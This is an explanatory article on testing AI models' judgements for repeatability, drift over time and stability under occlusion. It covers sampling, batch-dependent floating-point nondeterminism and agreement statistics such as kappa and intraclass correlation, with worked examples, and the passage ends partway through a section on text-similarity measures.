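# Measuring whether an AI model gives the same judgement twice: repeatability, drift over time, and stability when part of the input is hidden

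## What a stability test holds fixed and what it varies

AI models now grade essays, rate photographs and flag findings on medical scans, work that people used to do with a rubric or a checklist. A model used this way is a measuring instrument, and its users, like those of a thermometer or a school exam, need to know whether it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed. Stability testing checks this. Most of its ideas come from metrology, the science of measurement, and psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies tests. A stability test scores the model's *judgement*, meaning the label, grade or yes-or-no inside the answer, rather than the wording around it.

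### One photograph, four gradings

Suppose an analyst in a city planning office gives a model a photograph of a street and asks it to grade the upkeep of the buildings from 1 (derelict) to 5 (excellent). The model answers 4. Ten minutes later the analyst sends the same photograph and question in a new *session*, an interaction with no memory of the earlier one, and gets a 4 again. The analyst then blacks out the left third of the picture, where most of the buildings stand, and gets another 4. A month later the model gives the original photograph a 3.

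Each of the three later gradings changed a different part of the original set-up, so saying that the model's judgement was stable in two of the three would mean very little.

The repeat after ten minutes keeps everything the same, so any disagreement between the two judgements is the instrument's run-to-run variation. The amount of disagreement over many photographs is called the *noise floor*.

Grading the photographs again a month later changes the date. If the model gives a photograph a 3 instead of a 4, that is a *flip*, a change of judgement on one item. A single flip is not *drift*, which is a systematic change between two dates beyond run-to-run variation. (Other authors use "drift" differently.) If the model flips one photograph in five when it repeats the grading within ten minutes, the same rate after a month is not evidence of drift.

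Hiding part of an input is called *occlusion*. The blacked-out picture changes the evidence, so repeating the same grade is not necessarily good. The model may repeat a 4 because the buildings still in view support it, or because it relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the expected grade but isn't the evidence the question is about, such as an expensive car at the kerb. Ideally, the model shows *coherence under occlusion*, meaning that it keeps its judgement while the visible evidence still supports it, and weakens, changes or withholds the judgement when that evidence is hidden.

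The analyst was right to black out the picture on the same day as the original grading. If the analyst had waited a month, a changed grade could have come from either the delay or the black rectangle, with no way to tell which. The rule is to change one thing at a time, and most of the practical difficulty is in making sure that nothing else has changed.

### Tokens, temperature and endpoints

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. The setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it then picks. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula, where y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

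p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

If a model is choosing between only the tokens "4" and "3", with scores of 2 and 1, the probability of "4" is 73% at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. The formula for these probabilities divides by T, so at T = 0 the system by convention takes the most probable token instead. This should produce the same answer every time, but often it doesn't, partly because providers process many users' requests together in batches.

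The *log probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.31 for the "4" and −1.31 for the "3" at T = 1. It is useful because it can change even when the judgement does not. If the probability of the "4" fell from 73% to 55%, a model at temperature 0 would still answer 4.

A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text and answers in text. Researchers usually reach such models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An *endpoint* is the address at which a provider serves a particular model, and the same model name can be available at several endpoints.

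Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, used the vision-language model gemini-2.5-flash to score street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, including greenery and building condition, at temperature 0. Two different places in the same city differed by 1.19 points on average. Repeated calls on the same photograph differed by 0.01 points in a batch with 40 test images, and by 0.24 points in a later batch with 400 other images. Tan also had scores for those 400 images from two months earlier, and the two sets differed by 0.58 points. Random variation between calls does not explain all of this change, because it is more than twice the difference between repeated calls in the later batch, and scores on six of the twelve qualities had shifted in one direction, by up to 0.32 points.

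In Tan's experiments, the closest equivalent to the black rectangle is a narrower field of view, which cuts off the edges of the scene. With another model, qwen2.5-vl-72b-instruct, the narrowest view changed three of the twelve scores by more than the noise floor, all towards a worse-looking street.

### Terms from metrology and psychology

The official definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012), which defines *repeatability* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements made over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. *Reproducibility* is the closeness of agreement when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. *Intermediate precision* falls between the two and applies to repeats over an extended period with the same procedure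 and location. *Accuracy* is a separate property, defined as closeness to the true value. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly repeatable but inaccurate because it always reads two degrees too high.

These terms need slight adjustment for model judgements. Accuracy becomes the share of judgements that match the correct answer. Reproducibility becomes the agreement between judgements when a stated condition changes, such as the wording of the question, the hardware or the provider. Readers can't interpret a claim that a model is "82% reproducible" unless they know what the tester changed.

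Psychologists group most of this under *reliability*. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, describes it as consistency across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, carries two of the standard varieties over to language models. *Test-retest reliability* is the stability of scores when the same instrument goes to the same respondent on separate occasions. *Parallel-forms reliability* is the consistency of scores across prompts that differ in form and agree in meaning. The correspondence with metrology is close, though not exact:

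| What changes between two gradings | Term for model judgements | Nearest term in metrology | Nearest term in psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, within a short time | Repeatability | Repeatability | Test-retest reliability, short interval |
| The date | Drift, if the change is systematic and exceeds the noise floor | Intermediate precision; instrumental drift | Test-retest reliability, long interval |
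| The wording | Reproducibility across wordings | Reproducibility | Parallel-forms reliability |
| The visible evidence | Response to occlusion | Blank indication | No close match |

The last row is the loosest fit. In JCGM's sense, a blank indication is the reading an instrument gives on a sample that should not contain the thing of interest, such as pure water in a chemical test. Covering all the buildings and asking the model to rate their upkeep is similar, since a confident 4 would not be based on any visible building.

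Models can do well in one row of the table and badly in another. Lin describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in a set of moral dilemmas, and many of the models' preferences reversed. These models might still give the same answers every time if the labels were left unchanged.

The tester chooses which row to test, and that choice determines what counts as error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, emphasise that the conditions a tester allows to vary across repeats are the sources of measurement error, and that no choice of conditions is right for every purpose. They give the example of an examiner who wants to know how far results would hold up with other questions on another day, but who computes a coefficient from one sitting. The coefficient ignores the effect of the day, so it will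 probably be too high. Similarly, ten calls to a model in one afternoon support a claim only about that afternoon.

"Measurement" may also be the wrong word for some of a model's judgements. A grade from 1 to 5 is what JCGM calls an ordinal quantity, which has an order but no unit. The vocabulary's examples include a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. Differences between such values have no physical meaning, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. A label such as "benign" is a nominal property, which the 2012 text excludes from measurement. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the members agreed to put the final draft of a new edition, with an expanded treatment of nominal properties, to a six-month vote. Because of these distinctions, a model's labels, ordered grades and true numerical scores call for different agreement formulas.

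### What a clean repeat requires

A repeat is clean when the tester can rule out every difference except the one under test. For a model, this requires a fresh session with memory off, a byte-for-byte identical input, a record of the model version and settings, and a fixed rule for extracting the judgement from the model's response.

Opening a new chat window may not give a fresh session, since some chat applications carry notes from earlier conversations into later ones. How the model is accessed also matters. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate metaphors in two independent sessions and correlated the ratings. The correlations were 0.98 or 0.99 through the API and ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT interface. The API and the interface can differ in several ways, including hidden instructions and sampling settings, so the gap can't be attributed to memory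 in particular, but it is reason to treat the name "GPT-4o-mini" as an incomplete description of what was tested.

Questions asked in the same session can also affect each other's answers. To avoid this, *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models* (2026) sent each question separately, with five independent runs per question, when it rated participants' photographs for greenness and related features. Tan put all twelve questions in one prompt and found that reordering them changed a score by 0.53 points.

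A repeat needs byte-identical input because image files that look the same can get different scores. Tan saved the same photographs at quality 88 and quality 92 in JPEG, a compressed image format with an adjustable quality setting. The scores differed by 0.52 points, which is 43% of the average difference between two places in a city. Any step that re-encodes the image, such as taking a screenshot or sending it through a messaging app, can therefore spoil a repeat. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which changes if any byte changes. Tan stored every response under a hash of the whole request, covering the image, the text, the model name and the settings.

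The later of Tan's two batches used a seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices, and the earlier one did not. This probably didn't affect the comparison, because within the later batch two calls with the same seed differed about as much as two calls with different seeds (0.25 and 0.23 points). The missing records are a more serious problem. Tan reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers. OpenRouter returned the model's name and provider but no version, and it served that name from several Google endpoints. Tan knows which endpoint handled the later batch but has no record for the earlier one. The shift of 0.58 points is real, but it could reflect an updated model, a different endpoint, or both.

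*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends recording the provider, model, version, query date, temperature and other settings, exact prompts and raw outputs. It lists "silent provider updates" among the common failures, and the query date is sometimes the only safeguard against them.

The record should include the model's settings, because repeatability depends on them as well as on the model. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) ran three fine-tuned models five times each with random sampling switched on, and exact repeatability of the marks was between 36% and 50%. The paper points out that always taking the most probable token would remove that source of variation, so the figures describe the models only under sampling. The record should also include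 the number of runs, because the share of items on which every run agrees can only fall or stay the same as runs are added. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) reports the share of trials that changed across three runs, while Atil and colleagues used ten.

### Scoring the judgement apart from the wording

"The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are different strings but the same judgement. Atil and colleagues, who give this example, therefore ran each question ten times at temperature 0 and measured how often all ten texts were identical and, separately, how often all ten extracted answers were. Their models date from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o never produced ten identical texts for any question, yet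 all ten answers agreed on 95% of questions. On college mathematics it also never produced ten identical texts, but all ten answers agreed on only 50% of questions. Comparing only the texts would have made the two tasks look equally unstable.

A measure of textual similarity can also miss a change in judgement. Two long reports on a scan may match word for word except that one has "no" before "fracture". Their similarity score would be very high, although their conclusions about the fracture are opposite.

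Separating the two requires an extraction rule, and a bad rule can distort the results more than the model does. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a common rule for multiple-choice questions: take the last capital letter in the answer. This works on "The answer is C." but fails on a long justification, where the last capital belongs to an unrelated word. On questions with four options, all three comparison methods scored below 25% under this rule, worse than guessing. The researchers replaced it with a parser that accepts only the permitted options and looks for them in a fixed order, starting with a bolded letter and then the phrase "answer is". If the parser could not settle an answer, a second language model returned either a letter or "NONE". Because the second model's verdicts might also vary, the researchers stored each one for reuse.

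Answers that contain no judgement need a rule, fixed before the test. An accuracy test can mark a refusal as wrong, as *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* does. For repeatability, it is less clear whether two refusals in a row count as agreement. Dropping all such items is risky, because the remaining ones may be the easy ones. In the exam-grading study, a fourth model, Donut, gave a readable mark in all five runs on only nine of the 291 criteria in the test set, and the researchers declined to compare its reliability with that of the other models.

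## Why the same input can give different answers

### Sampling

At any temperature above 0, the software draws each token at random. A model can therefore give the tokens "4" and "3" exactly the same scores as last time and still write a different grade. The formula given earlier for turning scores into probabilities is called the *softmax*. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, it simplifies to:

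p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Here p is the probability of the higher-scoring token and d is the gap between the two scores. In the earlier example d = 1, so at T = 1 the model writes "4" 73% of the time. Two runs agree if both give a 4 or both give a 3, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 61%. Agreement rises to 79% at T = 0.5 and falls to 53% at T = 2, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

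A seed can make token sampling repeatable, but only if the serving software ties it to the individual request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced such a seed for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's seeded outputs stayed the same as long as every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 test conditions where one other request used temperature 0 or top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens.

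Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but several recent models don't offer that setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page allows only 1.0 or no value. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating the same restriction. Testers using these models have to treat sampling as part of the instrument and measure its effect by repeating calls.

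### Rounding and batch size

At temperature 0, the remaining variation comes mostly from arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. BF16 has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half of the gap and is rounded away. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

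To compute a score, a model adds up thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers and a chip with two processing cores. If the row is the only one in the batch, each core takes half of it, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows, and each row's total is ((a + b) + c) + d. When a model is generating text, the rows belong to different users' requests, so the number of requests in the batch sets the order of addition. That number depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

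Prefix caching can have the same effect. Serving software keeps its intermediate results for the start of a recent prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. Xin and colleagues explain that this reuse changes how the additions are grouped. If a tester sends the same question twice within a minute, the arithmetic may therefore differ slightly the second time.

Randomness in parallel hardware is an incomplete explanation for these differences, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). In this common explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues give, thousands of cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. Some operations do add in order of arrival, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times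 on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, gives results identical to the last bit.

Thinking Machines Lab got different results when it multiplied one row on its own and as part of a batch of 2,048, although each result was the same on every rerun. The server would therefore give identical answers to an identical set of requests. Its answers look random to any one user because other users' requests keep changing. This would also happen on chips other than GPUs. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit either explanation, since they compare different batch sizes and hardware and don't repeat a single configuration.

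The remedy is to use *batch-invariant* kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. It is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). With ordinary kernels, the model wrote 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical throughout.

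Queens is part of New York City, so a tester scoring the birthplace would probably have recorded no flip. Xin and colleagues measured how often load changes the judgement as well as the text. They gave two models the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set at temperature 0, with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its text on 790 problems and its final answer on 33 (2.5%). Llama-3.1-70B changed its text on 484 and its answer on 16 (1.2%). Each model's accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points, presumably because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out, so accuracy alone would not have revealed them.

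### Near-ties

Rounding errors are tiny, so they usually matter only when two tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the top token changes only if the errors shift the gap d between the top two tokens' logits by more than d. The softmax at T = 1 gives d = ln(p₁ / p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two tokens' probabilities. The gap is 2.9 for probabilities of 95% and 5%, 1.0 for 73% and 27%, and only 0.04 for 51% and 49%.

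Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question that were identical until the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities, changed by about 0.125 between runs. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if both logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them could explain the flip.

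A shift of that size would flip a photograph that the model grades 4 with a probability of 51%, but not one that it grades 4 with a probability of 73%. Flips at temperature 0 are therefore concentrated among borderline items, and the noise floor depends on the choice of items as well as on the model. A test set made up of ruins and freshly painted villas would give a lower noise floor than a set of middling terraces, even on the same server. (The sensitivity of near-tied inputs also makes them useful for detecting that a provider has changed its model.)

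### Long reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers can't switch the reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra. At each token, the model's top choices may be nearly tied. Since the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, a single different word can change the rest of the text.

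Two runs on the same input are more likely to diverge when the output is long. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, they will still be identical after 100 tokens in 99% of cases, but after 10,000 tokens in only 37%. Runs that diverge can still reach the same judgement, but from different arguments.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems, AIME'24 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

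| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 is so high partly because AIME'24 is so short. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On MATH500 the reasoning models were only slightly less stable than the others. Their answers varied much more in length than the others' did. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of that difference comes from the token limit, which was 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the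 other two.

Number format made more difference than anything else in the study. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged at some point on over 90% of problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. A compromise, storing the model's weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. All four models in the study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

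Yuan and colleagues recommend that testers who can't choose the number format sample each problem many times and report the average. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24 under six configurations. The standard deviation of average accuracy across those configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem to 0.4 with 64.

### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they add numbers in the same order at every batch size, even where another order would be faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang.

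The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

Two systems from the second half of 2026 avoid most of this slowdown by keeping fast kernels and controlling the conditions in which they run. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates its answer, so that the order of addition stays the same. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues' Detent fixes in advance the few values that would otherwise let the batch affect which kernel is chosen. Its time per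 output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program. The worst slowdowns in those modes came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

These options are mainly for testers who run an open-weight model themselves. vLLM's *Batch invariance* page lists support for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs sharing the model from the guarantee, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that driver and library updates can also alter the arithmetic. A deterministic server would give a photograph on the border between 3 and 4 the same grade every time, but the next software update could change that grade.

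### Differences between sessions

So far, both requests have reached the same model with the same input. With a hosted service, that isn't guaranteed.

The input can differ even when the tester types the same words. A chat application may add notes from earlier conversations and a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or the application places before the user's message and can change without notice. Repeating the question within one conversation also changes the input, because it then includes the model's previous answer. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 models also receive their reasoning from earlier turns by default.

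A service may also return a stored copy of an earlier response, which makes a judgement look perfectly repeatable when the model has run only once.

Sometimes a different model answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that decline certain requests, and developers can choose to have Anthropic re-run those requests on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. A tester who turns this option on and doesn't record which model answered could mistake a change of model for a flip.

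The same model may run on different machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had many bad answers and others had none.

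Anthropic also found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, because two steps in the calculation used different number formats and could produce different top tokens. Engineers worked around the fault in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed another bug. It gave completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's routine evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting.

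Repeats sent in quick succession are not independent, because of sticky routing and shared load. Ten calls in one minute may all go to the same server at the same level of traffic, and the noise floor they give will be too low for judgements collected over a whole day. This may partly explain why Tan's repeated calls differed much more in the later batch than in the earlier one, although the images, and possibly the endpoints, were different too. Spreading the repeats over the same hours and days as the real judgements gives a more realistic noise floor.

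## Scoring repeatability

The planning analyst now grades five street photographs in three fresh sessions each, on the same afternoon and with the same settings.

| Photograph | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the five photographs got the same grade all three times, and the grades for the other two varied by one point. Depending on the formula, the repeatability of these fifteen grades is 60%, 73%, 0.67, 0.95 or about one point.

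### Agreement between runs

*All-runs agreement* is the share of items that got the same judgement in every run. For N items, with s_ir as the grade of item i in run r:

A = (number of items with max_r s_ir = min_r s_ir) / N

Here A is 3/5, or 60%. It suits uses where any flip matters, such as a pass mark, but its value depends on the number of runs. If a model gives an item its usual label 95% of the time, the probability that all runs agree on that item is 90.5% for two runs, 77% for five and 60% for ten.

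*Pairwise agreement* doesn't have this problem. It is the share of pairs of runs that match, averaged over items. If n_ic of the R runs gave item i the judgement c, the share for that item is:

P_i = Σ_c n_ic (n_ic − 1) / (R (R − 1))

Photographs A, C and E each score 1. B and D each score 1/3, with one matching pair out of three, so the average is 11/15, or 73%. The remaining 27% is the noise floor for flips.

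Some papers instead report the *majority share*, which is the share of runs that gave an item its most common judgement. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of whether models disclose that they are AI, reports both figures. For Claude Opus 4.6 answering in text, all five runs agreed in 82% of cases, while the majority share averaged 94.7%. The majority share is higher partly because it can't fall below 60% with five runs and two possible answers.

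Average scores can hide changes in individual scores, as accuracy did when Xin and colleagues varied the server load. In *ListQA* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, but 10% to 14% of individual answers got a different score at least once.

### Agreement beyond chance

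Runs can also agree because nearly every item gets the same label. Imagine a model that reads 100 scans twice and flags two fractures each time, with only one scan flagged in both runs. The runs agree on 98% of scans, but on only one of the three scans that either run flagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each run assigned labels at random, at the frequencies observed in that run. For the scans, p_e is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, so kappa is only 0.49.

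Cohen's kappa compares two runs. For more than two, *Fleiss' kappa* uses the average pairwise agreement as p_o and calculates p_e from the label frequencies across all runs. Each grade from 1 to 5 appears three times in the analyst's table, so p_e is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and kappa is (0.733 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.67.

Both versions penalise a change from 4 to 5 as much as a change from 1 to 5. *Weighted kappa* penalises each disagreement by its size, usually squared. For runs 1 and 2 in the table, ordinary kappa is 0.75 and weighted kappa is 0.94. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also be weighted. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for messy data because it still works when some judgements are missing, as happens when a model refuses to answer.

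Whether testers need a chance correction depends on how often each label occurs. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' output. Over five runs at temperature 0, agreement never fell below 95.5%. The paper found that Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, added little, and concluded that percentage agreement was enough. That may be right for its data, but percentage agreement would be a poor measure for a fracture detector that rarely flags anything, because its runs would agree on most scans by chance.

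These coefficients also vary widely between studies. On MT-Bench, a set of questions often used to compare chatbots, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found alphas of 0.27 to 0.56 over three runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found alphas of 0.92 to 0.99 for 14 judges on the same benchmark. Qwen 3 models appear in both studies, with alphas of 0.56 and 0.99, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. The form of the judgement, the prompt and the settings probably matter as much as the model.

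### Intraclass correlation

For numerical grades, the usual coefficient is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It estimates how much of the variance in single grades comes from differences between items and how much from differences between runs. The simplest version, ICC(1,1), treats the runs as interchangeable. It uses two mean squares, one between items and one within them:

MSB = R Σ_i (x̄_i − x̄)² / (N − 1)

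MSW = Σ_i Σ_r (x_ir − x̄_i)² / (N (R − 1))

ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (R − 1) MSW)

Here x_ir is the grade of item i in run r, x̄_i is the item's average and x̄ is the overall average. The five photographs average 2, 4.33, 3, 4.67 and 1, and the overall average is 3, so MSB is 3 × 9.56 / 4 = 7.17. Only the grades of B and D vary between runs. Each adds 0.67 to the sum in MSW, so MSW is 1.33 / 10 = 0.133. The ICC is (7.17 − 0.133) / (7.17 + 0.267) = 0.95.

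A high ICC means that run-to-run variation is small compared with the differences between items, so the ICC depends on which items the tester chose. For photographs B and D alone, with the same grades, the ICC is −0.2, because the grades differ less between the two photographs than between runs of the same photograph. Adding a few ruins and freshly painted villas to a test set will raise the ICC even if the grades for terraced houses in middling condition are as erratic as before.

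Papers often say "ICC" without naming the version, which can matter. ICC(3,1) ignores any constant shift between runs. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives its formula:

ICC(3,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) MS_E)

MS_R is the same as MSB, k is the number of runs, and MS_E is the variation left within items after removing differences between the runs' averages. Suppose four photographs get 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the next. No photograph gets the same grade twice, but ICC(3,1) is a perfect 1, while ICC(1,1) is 0.74.

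In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 70 pieces of reasoning twice, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they reflected an assigned set of values. ICC(3,1) was 0.85. Sela reports separately that the second set of ratings was 0.07 higher on average. ICC(3,1) ignores any difference in average between the two sets, so it is a poor choice for detecting drift.

Other versions of the ICC, written with a k in place of the final 1, describe the average of k runs and give higher values. For the analyst's photographs, the ICC for the average of three runs is (MSB − MSW) / MSB = 0.98. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) found single-run values of 0.93 to 0.99 for several of its measures, and values very close to 1 for the average of four runs. The paper considers the single-run value realistic for a system that calls the model once.

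### Variation in points

The *within-item standard deviation*, s_w, is the square root of MSW. It gives the run-to-run variation in the units of the scale, here √0.133 = 0.37 points. Unlike the ICC, it doesn't rise or fall just because the items are more or less alike. MSW is the average of the items' variances, and the root should be taken after averaging. Averaging the five standard deviations directly gives 0.23, which is too low.

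The *repeatability coefficient* turns s_w into a limit for the difference between two runs:

RC = 1.96 × √2 × s_w ≈ 2.77 s_w

The formula includes √2 because both runs vary, and 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The coefficient for the photographs is 1.01, so two gradings of the same photograph should differ by more than about one point only 5% of the time. A later change of two points would be hard to explain by run-to-run variation.

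The repeatability coefficient's weak point is its assumption that the noise is roughly normal and similar for every item, which is often false for a model's grades. Photographs A, C and E didn't vary at all, while the coefficient for B and D alone would be 1.6. The overall coefficient of 1.01 is therefore too large for A, C and E and too small for B and D. The ICC and the repeatability coefficient also assume equal steps between grades, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee.

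### A model that always answers 4

Suppose a second model gives every photograph a 4, whatever the photograph shows. A third does the same, except that one of its fifteen grades is a 5.

| Measure | The analyst's model | Always 4 | Always 4, with one 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-runs agreement | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 | undefined | −0.07 |
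| ICC(1,1) | 0.95 | undefined | 0 |
| Within-item standard deviation | 0.37 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Repeatability coefficient | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The model that always answers 4 scores best of the three on agreement and on the repeatability coefficient. Its ICC is undefined (0/0) because its grades vary neither between photographs nor between runs. Kappa is also undefined, because chance agreement is 100%. If a single grade changes to 5, the ICC becomes defined and equals exactly 0.

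A tester who reported only agreement would pick the useless model. A tester who reported only the ICC could reject a good model because all the photographs happened to deserve a 4. Reporting both, together with a count of how often each grade occurred, prevents either mistake. (None of these measures involves the correct grade, so a model could also do well on all of them and be wrong every time.)

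### Similarity of whole texts

Some answers contain no grade or label to compare. Testers then often fall back on text similarity, either by counting shared words or by using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes to represent a text's meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. With e_r as the embedding of answer r, the repeatability of the answers to one question is the average over all pairs:

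S = 2 / (R (R − 1)) × Σ_{r<s} cos(e_r, e_s)

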